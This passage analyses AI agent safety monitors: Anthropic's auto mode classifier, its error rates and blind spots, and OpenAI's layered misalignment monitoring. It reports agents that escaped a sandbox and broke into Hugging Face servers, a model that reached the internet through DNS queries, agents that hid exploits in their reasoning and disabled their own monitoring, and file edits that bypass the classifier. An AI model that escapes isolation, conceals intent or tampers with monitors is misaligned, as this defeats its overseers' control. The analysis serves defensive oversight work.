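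The second stage can only remove flags, so adding it always lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. Here the gain in precision justifies any loss of recall. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, precision would be about 1% with the first stage alone and about 17% with both. The formulas don't require the two stages' errors to be independent, because r₂ and f₂ describe only cases that the first stage has already flagged. For the same reason, the formulas can't be used to predict how the second stage would perform after a different first stage. Because both stages read the same text, the second can correct errors the first made by reading hastily, but not errors caused by facts missing from the text.

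The miss rate of 17% corresponds to 9 of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The interval for the false-positive rate is only 0.3% to 0.5%, if the 10,000 calls were independent. Anthropic therefore knows much more precisely how often auto mode interrupts harmless work than how often it lets a dangerous action through. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases (3 of 52 is 5.8% and 4 of 52 is 7.7%), so it may be an average over repeated runs.

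Anthropic drew the 52 cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which adds further uncertainty.

### Misread consent and what follows a block

When the classifier missed a violation because it misjudged consent, it had still identified the action as dangerous. In one case, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to a project) as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt, but every fix did more harm than good.

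The classifier gives great weight to anything in the user's messages. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, reports that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the user's own input contained the instruction for it. That may be correct if the user is entitled to give the instruction, but it is a problem for subagents, because the main agent's instructions replace the user's messages and every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when an agent delegates a task, while the user's real request is still visible, and again when the subagent returns its work.

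After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the restriction. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

The agent can continue after a false alarm, so it usually needs only one more attempt. If each false alarm ended the session, auto mode would be almost unusable for long tasks. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless calls to the classifier has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

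About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. The same arithmetic weakens this evidence, because false alarms alone would produce blocks at that rate if each session had about 26 harmless calls.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic compared auto mode with the human approval it replaces. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and approving the prompt did no damage.

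Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. Testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed. People who click through prompts are therefore a poor second layer, and the prompts also take time.

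The study has several limitations as evidence about developers at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easy for a language model to recognise, and Anthropic's analysis of real misses suggests that unclear consent is the harder problem. Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate for either side. A monitor that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, although this is unlikely to explain auto mode's score, given the 0.4% false-positive rate measured earlier on employees' traffic. Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product.

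Evidence from real use also supports this. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and they may choose manual approval because their work is riskier. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

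In a third comparison, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and its miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen.

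Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried to redirect agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other content. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test shows very little about what the classifier contributed.

### A test with 128 ambiguous requests

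Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much less favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In April 2026 they tested auto mode on tasks where an agent can easily change more than it is allowed to. They wrote 128 requests of four kinds: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The wording ranged from exact commands to hints such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each request came with a fixed list of the items the agent was allowed to change, and similar items that it had to leave alone.

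The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus compared each one with the list:

| Actions | Unauthorised | Of these, missed | Authorised | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to project files, which skip the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| Actions that reached the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

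Errors compound here too. The classifier received 64% of the unauthorised actions and caught 30% of those, so auto mode as a whole caught 19%. In one example, the classifier blocks a command that would cancel a colleague's job, but in the test environment the agent can also cancel the job by deleting it from a file called `jobs.json`. Agents edited the file when the usual command was unavailable, and Ji and colleagues found no sign that they did so to avoid the classifier.

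The unchecked edits explain only the difference between 70% and 81%. Most of the gap from Anthropic's 17% comes from differences between the test cases. Anthropic used 52 actions that somebody had noticed and considered dangerous, whereas Ji and colleagues counted any change to an item outside the permitted list and deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. The 17% comes from those 52 actions, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a rate on production traffic. Only Anthropic's false-positive rate comes from ordinary traffic.

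The classifier also lacked facts it needed. If a user asks the agent to cancel "the stale jobs", the list showing who owns each job is a tool result, which Anthropic removes from the classifier's input. The classifier must then either accept the agent's choice, and miss the cases where the agent chose wrongly, or block whatever the user didn't name, and stop legitimate work. This would help explain why both error rates were high. For services and jobs that many people depend on, the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

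The 81% miss rate also has weaknesses. Tasks that involve deleting stored files account for 78 of the 115 misses, and without these tasks the miss rate is 64%. In the test, editing a local file counted as deleting the stored object. With most real storage services, that edit would not delete the object, but it would in projects where another system automatically applies whatever the files describe, as is common for server configurations. A person who checked 50 of Claude Opus's labels agreed with 44 of them. Ji and colleagues report that changing the six disputed labels moves the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, but the same rate of disagreement over all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels.

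The agent completed 42 tasks (32.8%) safely with auto mode and 38 (29.7%) without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

An organisation should use Anthropic's figures as a guide to obviously dangerous actions and those of Ji and colleagues as a warning about vague requests in shared systems. Some details will have changed since April, but *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested auto mode in October and reports that allowed file operations inside the working directory still skip the classifier. The shop would have a similar gap if its agent could change a customer's balance in a spreadsheet that no monitor reads. It could close the gap with a formal rule on that file, without sending every edit to a language model.

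### OpenAI's layers

Auto mode decides whether to allow an action before it runs, while OpenAI's internal monitoring mostly examines what agents have already done, which leaves time for longer investigations. In March 2026, OpenAI described a system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its strongest models, reviewed 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic and passed serious cases to people within 30 minutes.

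That system did not cover every run that used tools, and the gap turned out to matter. In July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors active in those evaluations, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports. OpenAI then extended its monitoring and described the new version on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* gives an account of its layers:

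- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, like the one Raghav trained. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms. Its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal coding traffic skip this layer and go straight to the next.
- Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.
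- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the whole history and run code to examine evidence. One version looks for security incidents that need a response, and another for behaviour worth studying.
- Layer 3, for sensitive work, compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation before deciding whether to alert a person.

High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, where paging is switched on. Some critical alerts also pause the agent's work automatically.

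*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes systems by Anthropic and Google DeepMind that, like OpenAI's, start with a probe that takes little compute and pass suspicious cases to a language model. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind systems detect misuse by people.

Every layer that can dismiss a case adds a chance of missing a real violation. If four layers pass on 95%, 90%, 90% and 95% of the violations that reach them, the chain catches 73%. But layer 3 has an advantage over auto mode's second stage because it brings in new evidence. For example, a network log can record a connection that is missing from the transcript.

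Activity that the probes dismiss would normally never reach the later layers, and OpenAI is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. It therefore sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they dismiss. This sample catches few additional violations. If the probes catch 90%, it raises the share that reaches the reviewer only to 90.5%. It is mainly useful for measuring what the probes miss, since each violation in the sample represents about 20 in the dismissed activity. If the probes missed 59 violations, the sample would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The sample can't reveal violations that the reviewer also overlooks.

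OpenAI's reviewer reads the agent's reasoning, while Anthropic withholds that reasoning from its classifier. The two choices suit different tasks. Reasoning may reveal that an agent whose actions look harmless intends to deceive someone, but it may also contain a persuasive excuse for an action that needs permission. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary.

If training penalises whatever a monitor flags in an agent's reasoning, the agent can also learn to conceal its intentions. OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in their training tasks but wrote reasoning that hid this. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training run. Organisations should also prevent agents from tampering with their monitors. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents have weakened their monitoring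 during ordinary tasks.

To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from July. The monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the real break-in at Hugging Face, which would have been ample time to intervene. But OpenAI had strengthened the system after studying this incident, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay. One recorded incident also can't show how often the monitors raise false alarms.

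A case from September is better evidence because it happened live. During a training run, a model used DNS queries, which normally look up the numerical addresses of websites, to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The network restrictions were fixed rules that had a gap. The learned monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI paused its most advanced reinforcement learning while it strengthened the isolation.
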